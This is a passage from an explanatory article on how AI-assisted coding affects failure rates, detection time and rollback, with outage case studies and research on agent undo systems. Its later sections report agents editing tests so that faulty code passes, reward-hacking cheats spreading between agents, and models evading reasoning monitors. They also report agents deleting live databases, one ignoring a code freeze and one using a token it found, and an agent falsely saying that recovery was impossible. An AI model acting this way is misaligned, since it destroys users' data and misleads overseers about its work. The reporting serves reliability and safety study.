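| He and colleagues | Records from one company | Reverts | Developers | 1.4 times as many |

DORA concluded that strong engineering practices offer some protection from AI's side effects, while Faros found that organizations with such practices deteriorated as much as the rest. Faros attributes this, its main disagreement with DORA, to surveys, because developers feel more productive long before they notice the damage. Surveys can't be the whole explanation, because sources that use system records also disagree with each other. Faros found 11.7% fewer deployments per week in the tenth of its data that covers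 them, while Reock found double-digit increases in most groups of organizations.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Suppose a bad deployment breaks payments and sets off alarms in three services, and an engineer ends the outage by turning off a feature flag. DX would record one failed deployment, Faros might well record three incidents, and He and colleagues would record no reverts.

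AI also seems to be making pull requests larger, which raises the number of incidents per pull request, just as larger batches raise the change failure rate. Reock found that pull request size nearly doubled while AI use was spreading, and the median at the company that He and colleagues studied grew from 35 lines to 61.

People who adopt AI early also differ from those who don't. At that company, early adopters were nearly two standard deviations more productive before they started using AI, so comparing users with non-users would have credited AI with a difference that already existed. Such comparisons are also getting harder to make. According to the publisher O'Reilly, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the most enthusiastic developers will no longer work without AI as part of a control group.

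The method used by He and colleagues avoids this problem for output, but it would work less well for incidents. A developer who adopts AI can break a service that her colleagues maintain. Those colleagues then have more incidents to handle even if they don't use AI, so they are no longer an unaffected comparison group.

The most useful data set would link each change to the person or AI that wrote it, the deployment that released it and any incident it caused. None of these sources has published results from such a data set. Faros divides incidents by pull requests and treats the result as the probability that a merged change causes an incident, but some incidents are unrelated to recent changes and others come from defects merged months earlier. He and colleagues had a detailed history of every pull request, but not the company's issue tracker or release records.

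### Whether recovery has slowed

The evidence on recovery time is much thinner. Reock reports that recovery times among DX's customers have tended to get longer, but doesn't say by how much. In the same period, developers' ratings of how easily they can debug live systems improved slightly. Reock suggests that faults in AI-written code may be harder to trace, especially if the developer who merged the code didn't fully understand it, but he presents this as a hypothesis for later quarters.

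In a Harness survey, developers who use AI coding tools several times a day reported an average recovery time of 7.6 hours. Harness says this is longer than for lighter users but doesn't say how much longer. The figure is low compared with DORA's 2025 survey, in which about 15% of respondents needed more than a week to recover, enough on their own to bring the average for the whole sample to at least 25 hours. Harness's heaviest AI users probably don't recover three times as fast as everyone else. More likely, the two surveys asked different people different questions, and a few very long recoveries dominate DORA's average.

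Long recoveries distort other averages, as they do in Brooker's example. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* argues that average recovery times don't represent how resilient a system is. Its evidence is the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of incident reports whose durations are similarly skewed.

Davidovič used simulations to test whether an average would reveal a known improvement in recovery times. Suppose the booking service has about 65 failures a quarter and its recovery times follow Brooker's example. If its engineers made every recovery 10% faster, the next quarter's average recovery time would still be higher than the last one's roughly a third of the time, purely because of chance differences between incidents.

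For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the service would need about 6,000 failures before the change and 6,000 after it, which would take 46 years at five failures a week. Few organizations have nearly that many incidents. According to Nash's slides, the three companies whose data Davidovič used had 350, 798 and 2,186, and the largest had only 609 in 2019. Larger changes are easier to detect, but even if the booking service's true average doubled, a comparison of two quarters would often show no significant difference.

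Average recovery time can also change when responders are no faster or slower than before. Suppose a team has ten failures a month and each takes an hour to repair. It starts using AI, which adds ten minor failures a month that take 12 minutes each. The average recovery time falls from 60 minutes to 36, although total downtime rises from ten hours to twelve. If the team then improved its tests and caught the minor faults before release, its average would return to 60 minutes and its recovery would appear to have got worse. The shift that Reock found could therefore mean that responders have become slower, or that organizations now prevent or filter out more of the easy failures.

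Nash adds that two incidents of equal length can differ greatly in how much they surprise the people handling them. Waiting an hour for a routine rollback to finish takes much less effort from a team than having six engineers search for a cause for an hour.

### More failures, with no clear change in recovery time

Organizations whose output has multiplied almost certainly have more failures in total now. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that went wrong would have had to fall by two-thirds to keep the number of failed pull requests level. The company's revert rate, the most favorable evidence here, fell by perhaps a fifth. Faros reported a 57.9% rise in monthly incidents, which also suggests that total failures rose and doesn't depend on how anyone counts pull requests.

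It is still unclear whether the average change has become riskier. DORA's surveys suggest that it has, Faros's records suggest anything from a large rise in risk to a fall, depending on the denominator, and reverts at one company suggest a slight improvement. Nobody has shown that recovery has become faster. Two companies with products to sell report that it has slowed, but neither has published a comparison that would show by how much.

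Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who use AI to write code, so we can infer little from it about agents that act alone. In Faros's data, agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own initiative. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI contributed to about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study, but the company introduced its own agents only in the last months.

With recovery times unchanged, the growth in failures alone would determine which services are in trouble. If failures rose to 2.4 times their earlier number and did the same average harm, a service that previously used 40% of its error budget on failed changes would now use 96%. The booking service, which uses about 75%, would need about 180%.

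## How long a bad change goes unnoticed

Responders can't repair a failure that nobody has noticed. The incident at the online shop lasted 50 minutes, and the first 25 passed before an alert went off. That fault was fairly easy to see, and less obvious ones can remain in a running system for months.

### How teams notice failures

The first warning usually comes from an alert, a rule that notifies a responder when a measurement crosses a threshold. The hotel-booking service might have an alert that goes off when more than 1% of requests fail over five minutes. It would go off within about a minute if a change broke 5% of requests, but never if a change broke 0.5%, even though failures at that rate would use up the service's 30-day error budget in six days.

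Alerts on delays can miss problems too. If one search in 200 takes an extra ten seconds, the average search time rises by only 50 milliseconds. Neither kind of alert helps when the service produces wrong results without failing or slowing down. For example, if a change makes it charge the wrong city tax, every booking still counts as a success.

A canary comparison can detect smaller problems because it measures the new version against the old one over the same period. A busy Monday or a supplier's outage affects customers on both versions, so it doesn't look like a fault in the change. But some faults in the change also affect both groups. If the new version writes damaged records to a shared database, customers on the old version run into them too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

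Teams also run synthetic checks, scripts that act like customers. One might book a test room every minute and check that the price is right, which would catch the tax error. If a change breaks 5% of bookings at random, this script takes 20 minutes on average to hit a failure. A script that pays by credit card will never detect a change that breaks only bookings paid for with gift cards.

The remaining way to learn of a bad change is from customers, who notice problems that nobody thought to measure. But they are slow, and most of them don't complain. If one affected customer in 50 writes in, and the support team alerts the engineers after five similar complaints, about 250 customers will have had the problem by then.

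### A canary comparison in numbers

Suppose 0.1% of the booking service's requests normally fail, and a change raises this to 0.2%. The service handles 200 requests a second. It sends 5% of them, or ten a second, to the new version and another ten a second to a control group on the old version.

The team wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when the change is harmless and an 80% chance of noticing the doubled error rate when it isn't. The usual formula for the number of requests per group is:

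n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.645 is the z-value for a one-sided 5% test, and 0.842 is the z-value for 80% power. The result is about 18,500 requests per group, which take 31 minutes to collect.

| Error rate on the new version | Requests per group | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 830 | 1.4 minutes |
| 0.2% | 18,500 | 31 minutes |
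| 0.15% | 61,700 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 0.11% | 1.3 million | 36 hours |

Detection time rises steeply for small faults because the difference in the denominator is squared. Detection also takes longer when there is less traffic. A service that could send only one request a second to its canary would need over five hours to detect a doubled error rate.

A single quiet fault does little damage in 31 minutes. Even if it affected the whole service, a fault that made an extra 0.1% of requests fail would take 25 hours to use as much error budget as one of the booking service's ordinary failures. But it would use the entire budget if nobody fixed it for 30 days, and the test misses one in five faults of this size.

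False alarms are a more immediate problem. At 100 changes a day, the test raises about five false alarms daily. If 2.5% of the changes are bad and each doubles the error rate, the test also raises two correct alarms a day. About five alarms in seven would then be false, and responders might well start ignoring the alarms. Comparing more measurements makes this worse. With ten independent measurements, each tested at 5%, a harmless change has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

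The team could demand stronger evidence, so that only one harmless change in 1,000 causes a false alarm. It would then get a false alarm about every ten days, but each comparison would need 46,300 requests per group and take 77 minutes.

### Which change is at fault

A team that makes 100 changes in a working day of a little over eight hours ships one every five minutes. When each comparison takes 31 minutes, the team is observing about six changes at once. If each new version includes the changes before it, the team can't tell from an alarm which of the six caused the problem.

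Testing one change at a time would show which change caused a problem, but the team could ship only 16 changes a day. The team could instead give each change its own canary and share one control group among them, but this would put 30% of users on unproven versions and wouldn't test the changes together. Splitting all traffic evenly between the old and new versions would cut the comparison to three minutes, fast enough to test changes one at a time, but every bad change would reach half the users.

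If the team accepts the overlap, it can roll back all six changes when an alarm goes off and look for the faulty one afterwards. The standard method is bisection, in which an engineer tests the version halfway through the sequence. If that version has the fault, the bad change is in the first half. Otherwise it is in the second. She then splits that half in the same way until one change is left. Six changes need at most three tests, and 100 need at most seven.

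Bisection is quick if a test can reproduce the fault on demand. With a two-minute test, a search through 100 changes takes at most 14 minutes. If the only symptom is a doubled error rate in live traffic, each step takes another 31 minutes, so the same search could take more than three and a half hours and would expose users to the fault again. A test can also miss the fault. If three tested versions in a row contain it, a test that detects it 80% of the time has only a 51% chance of detecting it in all three.

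Bisection also assumes that a single change caused the failure. If two changes are harmless alone but fail together, bisection identifies the later one, and its author may find nothing wrong with it.

### Latent defects and the Microsoft 365 outage

Canary comparisons detect only faults that appear while the canary is running. In July 2026 Microsoft deployed a fix to the gateway servers that connect customers to its email service, Exchange Online, and to many other Microsoft 365 services. The fix ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). On November 12 it caused an outage that lasted almost 24 hours.

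Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect that made servers unresponsive under increased load. Three conditions together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have done no harm without the defect. Its preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated fault.

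As servers failed, automated systems moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. More than 80% stopped responding in under two hours.

How long the problem went unnoticed depends on when one starts counting. The Teams traffic moved just after 8 p.m. New York time on November 11, and scattered servers began to fail, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Microsoft realized it had a larger problem about 15 hours later, at 11:30 the next morning. Microsoft's final report, as cited in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, puts the official start of the outage at the equivalent of 11:20. Detection therefore took ten minutes from the official start, 15 hours from the first server failures and more than three months from the faulty change, so a company that tracked only the first figure would overestimate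 how good its monitoring was.

The outage also lasted longer because the defect was old. Engineers rolled back recent updates, as responders normally would, but this didn't help because the faulty change was months old. They took about 15 hours to find the cause and begin deploying a fix, which restored the earlier working code. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats, according to a Reuters account of internal memos relayed by Landymore (2026) in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*. The diagnostic data they needed was in several tracking systems.

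Microsoft had tested the fix in its labs, and it normally also tries changes on small portions of its network. The lab machines had fewer processor cores than the newest production servers, and their simulated traffic didn't match real conditions. According to The Straits Times, Microsoft usually concentrates its tests on older, weaker machines because it expects those to fail first, but this defect was worse on powerful ones.

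Load-testing the newest hardware with some servers switched off would have created the rare conditions deliberately, with a better chance of exposing the fault in July than running a canary for longer. A longer canary would also have been impractical. Suppose a defect causes trouble only when maintenance and a traffic shift fall on the same weekday, and each happens independently on one weekday in ten. The two coincide on one weekday in 100, so the average wait is about 20 weeks, and no team can hold every change that long.

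Microsoft said the outage did not stem from AI or agents (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press), so the outage is evidence about latent defects in general, not about code written by AI.

The same goes for most of the other outages that month. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on November 13. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for payment delays on November 16, and Apple blamed an internal update for an outage the next day. The US government said nothing indicated that the latest outages were linked or caused by criminals.

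AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and their discovery set off a rush to install updates. The director of national intelligence said that this patching caused an outage at the National Security Agency. So AI can increase the rate of urgent changes even at an organization whose own engineers write all the code.

Latent defects accumulate in proportion to the rate of change. Suppose one in ten of the booking service's bad changes stays hidden for 15 weeks on average. At 200 changes a week, five are bad, so one latent defect enters every two weeks and an average of 7.5 are live at any time. At 400 changes a week, the average is 15. When one causes trouble, about 6,000 later changes are in place instead of 3,000. Bisection needs only one more step to search them, but it helps little if engineers can't reproduce the fault. More of the later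 changes may also depend on the bad one.

### Faults that agents hide or copy

An agent may have a reason to hide a defect, in the sense that its instructions or training reward passing a test, whereas the Microsoft engineers had none. Suppose an agent at the booking service changes how refunds work and a test fails because the refund is now too small. The agent could correct the code, or it could edit the test to expect the smaller amount. If it edits the test, the automated checks pass and the fault goes live. The weakened test also no longer protects against mistakes in later changes to refunds, whoever makes them.

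Monitoring the agent's reasoning is one possible safeguard, but OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade such monitoring, mostly in tests that instructed them to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its GPT-5.6 Sol model to violate safety and security restrictions.

Agents can also copy bad practices from each other, which would turn one hidden fault into many. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. The study counted an agent as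 cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without a planted example, a third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

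Catching the cheats afterwards only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 20% copied a cheat when it was unlabeled, and 82% copied the same cheat when the record showed it as accepted.

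In the largest experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

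A shared code repository resembles the record in these experiments because agents read earlier code before they write their own, and a merged change with passing tests looks accepted. If one agent weakens a test to get a change through, others may copy the approach until somebody removes it, and perhaps after that. The booking service would then face clustered failures, which cut its safe rate by more than half when they came in groups of five.

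The size of this effect in production is unknown. Most experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and most began with a planted cheat. Every task was a short puzzle with a faulty test that an honest agent could not pass, whereas most production tests are correct most of the time. The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The habit of cheating barely carried over to fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes. Of these agents, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents without exposure.

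Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that agents can't see or tailor their code to. For a software team, that would mean keeping some tests outside the repository that agents edit and having a person approve any change to the other tests.

### How many unproven changes are live

A live change is unproven until the team has watched it long enough to expect a fault to have appeared. By Little's law, the average number of unproven changes is the rate at which changes go live multiplied by that observation time.

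At 400 changes a week, spread evenly, the booking service has about one unproven change live at any time if 31 minutes of observation is enough to reveal a fault. That number rises to 57 if faults take a day to show, and to 400 if they take a week. When an alarm goes off, all of these changes are possible causes, and any of them could also contain a second, undetected fault.

Doubling the rate of change doubles the number of unproven changes unless the observation time halves, and agents can shorten that time only to a limited extent. They can search logs faster than people and write more synthetic checks, but they can't make customer requests arrive sooner. The canary needs 18,500 requests whether an agent or an engineer wrote the change. Replaying recorded traffic in a test environment would expose some faults sooner, though it wouldn't have exposed Microsoft's defect without the right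 hardware and load.

A team could therefore cap the number of unproven changes and use the cap to set its deployment rate. With a cap of 20, it could ship a change about every 90 seconds if faults show within 31 minutes, but only 20 changes a day if faults take a day to show. The right observation time depends on the kind of change. A fault in the booking page may show within minutes, while a change to hotels' month-end invoices stays unproven until the invoices go out.

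## What can be undone, and how fast

After a team notices a bad change, the harm continues until somebody undoes or repairs it. Suppose the hotel-booking service deploys a new payment page at 14:00, and at 14:40 the team discovers it is charging some guests twice. Engineers have five common ways to undo a change. The table gives rough times for them, though a large service can take longer.

| Method | What it restores | Usual time | What blocks it |
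|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a feature flag | The old behavior of one feature | Seconds to a minute | Nobody built a flag, or the old behavior no longer works |
| Shifting traffic to the old servers | The whole previous version | Seconds to minutes | The old servers are gone or can't read new data |
| Redeploying the old version | The whole previous version | Minutes to an hour or more | The old version can't read new data |
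| Reverting code | The code without one change | Tens of minutes to hours | Later changes depend on the bad one |
| Restoring data | The data as it was at an earlier moment | Minutes to many hours | No backup goes back far enough |

### How each method works

Turning off a feature flag is usually the fastest way to undo a change, because the new code stays on the servers but stops running. This only works if the flag already exists. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that adding one during an outage requires a deployment, which is what the team is trying to avoid.

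To shift traffic back, a team needs two complete sets of servers, one running the old version and one the new. It then sends all requests to the old set, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes as a nearly instant rollback. Running both sets doubles the cost of the servers, so teams usually shut down the old one after a while, and from then on they have to redeploy the old version to roll back.

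Redeploying puts the old version back on every server, usually one group at a time so the rest can keep working. If each group takes four minutes, redeploying to 5% of the servers at a time takes 80 minutes. For urgent rollbacks, AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* suggests replacing a third of the servers at a time, which would cut the total to 12 minutes.

A team can switch off a feature flag, shift traffic or redeploy without knowing what is wrong. AWS recommends protecting customers before establishing whether the new deployment caused the problem. When rollback is this easy, teams can use it freely. According to paddo, Stripe deployed its payment services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments because they failed checks, though Stripe hasn't said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

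Reverting removes one change and keeps the rest, which helps if the bad change went out with nine good ones. The result is a combination of code that nobody has run before, so it has to go through the build, the tests and a deployment like any other change.

All of these methods would stop the payment page from charging more guests twice, but none would refund the guests already charged twice. Restoring a backup can repair records that bad code damaged, but it also discards any valid records written since the backup. If the booking service returned its database to 14:00, it would lose 40 minutes of genuine bookings, and the guests would still have two charges on their cards. The engineers would do better to keep the database and write a script that finds and refunds the duplicate charges.

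Restoring a large database is slow, too. Copying two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours. Backups also cover only a limited period. Replit, a platform on which people build apps by instructing an AI agent, lets customers return a live database to any second of the past seven days by default. That wouldn't help against a latent defect that had been damaging records for 15 weeks. Replit's *Data recovery* guide warns that after restoring a database to one moment, customers can go back further but not forward again, so a mistyped time can destroy good data. It also warns that rolling back an app's code leaves its live data unchanged, so customers have to restore the data to the same moment separately.

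### Later changes build on the bad one

A rollback that takes ten minutes on Monday may be impossible by Thursday. Suppose guests of the booking service can cancel free of charge until 18:00, hotel time, a certain number of days before they arrive. The database stores only the number of days. Agents then make three changes:

- On Monday, they convert every deadline to an exact date and time in a new column, and the service stops filling in the old column. The new code uses the server's time zone, UTC, instead of the hotel's, so guests of Tokyo hotels see a deadline that is nine hours too late.
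- On Tuesday, they add an email that reminds guests of the deadline, which it takes from the new column.
- On Wednesday, they delete the old column, because nothing uses it anymore.

On Thursday a guest in Tokyo complains about a cancellation fee. The team could have redeployed the previous version on Monday evening, but now that version would fail on every booking because it reads a column that no longer exists. Reverting only Monday's code would break the reminders. Restoring the database from Wednesday morning would bring back the old column, but it would have no values for bookings made since Monday, and the team would lose more than a day of new bookings.

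The team has to fix forward by correcting the calculation, recomputing the deadlines and writing to the guests who saw wrong ones. It can't take back the reminders, and it may have to pay some cancellation fees itself.

Only Monday's change was faulty. The other two would have been harmless if somebody had noticed the fault first, so the risk depends on how many changes follow a fault before somebody notices it. If each later change has a 2% chance of depending on the faulty one, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 34 does. A team making 200 changes a week makes 34 in most of a working day, and a team making 400 does so in less than half a day. Doubling the rate of change therefore halves the time in which a clean rollback is likely.

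Sometimes a bad change prevents its own rollback. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* names protocol changes as the most common reason a deployment can't be rolled back. A protocol here is the format programs use to store or exchange data, or the rules they follow to communicate. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them after a rollback.

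A protocol change can be as small as one number. AWS gives the example of servers that signal each other every five seconds and close the connection if a signal is late. If a new version signals every ten seconds, servers on the old version will disconnect from it during both deployment and rollback. An engineer reading the code could easily miss this.

Other changes never pass through the deployment chain. In November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, changed the permissions on a database. According to paddo, a query then returned duplicate rows, which made a bot-detection file too large, and the file crashed Cloudflare's software. The outage lasted nearly six hours. Redeploying an earlier version of the software would have left the oversized file in place. An organization that lets agents edit settings and data files also needs a history of those edits and a way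 to reverse them.

### Expand, then contract

Engineers can keep a database change reversible by splitting it into steps. In the expand-then-contract method, they add the new format next to the old one, move over gradually, and remove the old format only when they're sure they won't need it. The booking service could have changed its deadlines like this:

1. Add the new column and write each deadline to both columns, but keep reading the old one.
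2. Fill in the new column for existing bookings.
3. Start reading the new column, behind a feature flag, and keep writing both.
4. After several weeks without trouble, stop writing the old column.
5. Delete the old column.

By Thursday the service would have reached the third step. The team could have switched off the flag, and guests would have seen correct deadlines again within a minute, because the old column was still up to date. Switching back starts to get harder only when the service stops writing the old column, because each new booking then has no value there.

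AWS describes a leaner method that writes only one format at a time. To switch stored data between two text formats, from XML to JSON, engineers first deploy a version that can read both but still writes XML. Then they deploy one that writes JSON. They can roll back either deployment on its own. But once some data is in JSON, they can't return to the original version, because it can't read that data. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the two deployments and checks that every server has received the first. It can stop supporting XML only after converting all the old data.

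AWS also practices rolling back in a test environment. Engineers put the new version on half of the servers, then on all of them, and then roll back in the same stages. An earlier test environment had only one server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran side by side, and a change that passed every test there caused errors in production.

An agent could write the code for all five steps in minutes, but the weeks of waiting would remain. Suppose 20 of the booking service's 400 weekly changes alter the database and each takes three weeks to complete. By Little's law, the service would have 60 unfinished database changes on average, and every other change would have to work with both the old and the new format of each.

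### The DynamoDB outage

Undoing a change doesn't necessarily end the outage it caused. On October 19, 2025, automation at AWS erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One AWS program draws up plans listing which addresses belong in the directory, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote that plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the other copy was deleting outdated plans, and it deleted the one the slow copy had just applied. This emptied DynamoDB's directory entry and left the system in a state that none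 of the copies could repair.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the timeline, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The directory entry becomes empty | – |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers trace the outage to DNS | 50 minutes |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the DNS information | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 5:28 AM | EC2, which rents out virtual servers, regains control of all its machines | 5 hours 40 minutes |
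| 10:36 AM | New virtual servers receive their network settings at normal speed | 10 hours 48 minutes |
| 1:50 PM | EC2 works normally | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| 4:05 AM the next day | Engineers restore the last clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service | 28 hours 17 minutes |

AWS's teams began investigating at once, so slow detection did not delay recovery. EC2 took 14 hours to return to normal. Restoring the DNS information took less than a fifth of that time, and the after-effects took up the rest.

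EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and depends on DynamoDB to keep renewing it. During the DynamoDB outage, the leases expired. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to set up so many new leases at once that the attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they limited new requests and restarted some of the management servers at 4:14 AM.

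Clearing that queue exposed a second backlog, of network settings for new virtual servers, so the servers started without working connections. Health checks then failed on healthy equipment, and an automatic safeguard took some of it out of service until engineers disabled the safeguard at 9:36 AM.

AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect. It is also adding a test of lease recovery and a limit on how much equipment the safeguard can remove. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, stresses that AWS attributed the outage to defective automation rather than AI-written code. But an agent with the same permissions could erase an address just as quickly, and would leave the same queues behind. A team calculating its harm limit should therefore measure recovery time until the last backlog clears, rather than stopping when the rollback is complete.

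### Undo systems for agents

When an agent only opens pull requests, engineers can redeploy an old version of the code, but there may be no old version to restore when an agent deletes files, runs database commands or calls other companies' services directly. Researchers have been adapting older ideas from databases and operating systems to make these actions reversible.

A checkpoint is a saved state to which a system can return. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a checkpoint system for sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code. The system restores files and memory together, because if it restored only the files, running programs could still hold the contents of files that no longer exist. It saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint, which in the paper's tests averaged 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files per step. A rollback took 1.9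 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 milliseconds for an existing sandbox, E2B, and 14 seconds for copying the files back and repeating the agent's earlier actions.

Mistakes inside a sandbox are very easy to undo by restoring a checkpoint. But this doesn't reverse what the agent has done outside the sandbox, such as changing a live database or sending an email.

For live systems, an agent can keep an undo log, which records how to reverse each action. It has to prepare the reversal before it acts, because the command that deletes a database doesn't contain the data needed to restore it. Every tool in *CoAgent* (2026) therefore has one part that saves whatever a reversal would need, such as a copy of the database, one that performs the action, and one that can undo it.

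*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses an undo log for agents that repair cloud services. The system scores how badly a service is doing based on its alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. The repair agent may run up to 20 commands before the system checks the score again. If the score has risen, for example from 15 to 30, the system reverses the commands, starting with the last, and the agent can try something else. The system rejects commands it couldn't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

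STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents on two sets of test problems, though the tests used models that are now far out of date. Its undo depends on a score. If a repair made a booking service charge the wrong city tax, no alert would go off and STRATUS would keep the change.

STRATUS also lets only one agent at a time change anything, which would be a severe restriction for an organization with hundreds of agents. Without this restriction, agents' actions can interleave, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists among the open problems of rollback. Suppose one agent raises a room's price from €100 to €120, and another then adds 10%, bringing it to €132. If the first increase was a mistake, the right price is €110. Restoring the saved price of €100 would also erase the second agent's increase.

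A database transaction is a group of actions that take effect together or not at all. An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car can't combine the bookings in one transaction, because the companies don't share a database. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the usual substitute, the saga, which pairs each step with a compensating action. If the flight booking fails, the agent cancels the hotel. Compensation may not restore the original state exactly. The hotel may keep a fee, and the only compensating action for a confirmation email is another email.

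Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore treat the email differently from the bookings. Their system makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the rest of the task has succeeded. They tested this in 500 trials in which the task failed, or the system abandoned it, and the email should not have gone out:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
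|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions alone | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email tool classified wrongly | 300 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two older methods also sent no emails wrongly, but they needed more code for each tool. In a separate test, the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, the checkpoint method completed 16, and the other methods completed two at most. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints therefore lies in holding back irreversible actions, not in recovering from ordinary errors. Atomix doesn't check what an email says, so if an agent writes to the wrong guest and no step fails, the email will be sent unless somebody has added a content check.

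Few agents in use can roll back their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback their rarest capability and finds that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still. Benchmarks give developers little reason to add rollback, because they score whether an agent acted correctly, not whether anyone could undo a wrong action. Some commercial products offer it. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a feature that restores files, databases, settings and code after an agent makes an unwanted change. But a Rubrik manager warned in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

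### Two databases that agents deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the agent had kept changing code during a freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Nothing in Replit's system enforced the warnings. Replit also used one database for testing and live data, so the agent could access the live records whenever it worked on the app.

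The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that he got the data back.

SaaStr writes that the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery. A responder who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. The agent had no sound basis for its answer because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit has since given the agent access to that documentation and separated test databases from live ones by default.

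In April 2026 another agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours, which is 12,000 times as long as the deletion.

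In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's account of an AI agent's deletion of a database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a deletion command. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's command took effect immediately and made the backups appear to be gone.

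Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the deleted data. Railway later restored it, apparently in full. The company keeps extra copies at another site in case a data center fails. It now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those made by direct command.

The delay applies only to deletions that Railway itself carries out. A customer who deletes tables inside a running database gets no grace period. The user docrocket-mad reported doing this in a post on Railway's user forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

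SaaStr and PocketOS recovered because copies of their data survived the agents' commands. A backup that an agent can delete with the same credentials as the original gives little protection, so at least one copy should be stored where the agent can't delete it.

### Harm that no rollback repairs

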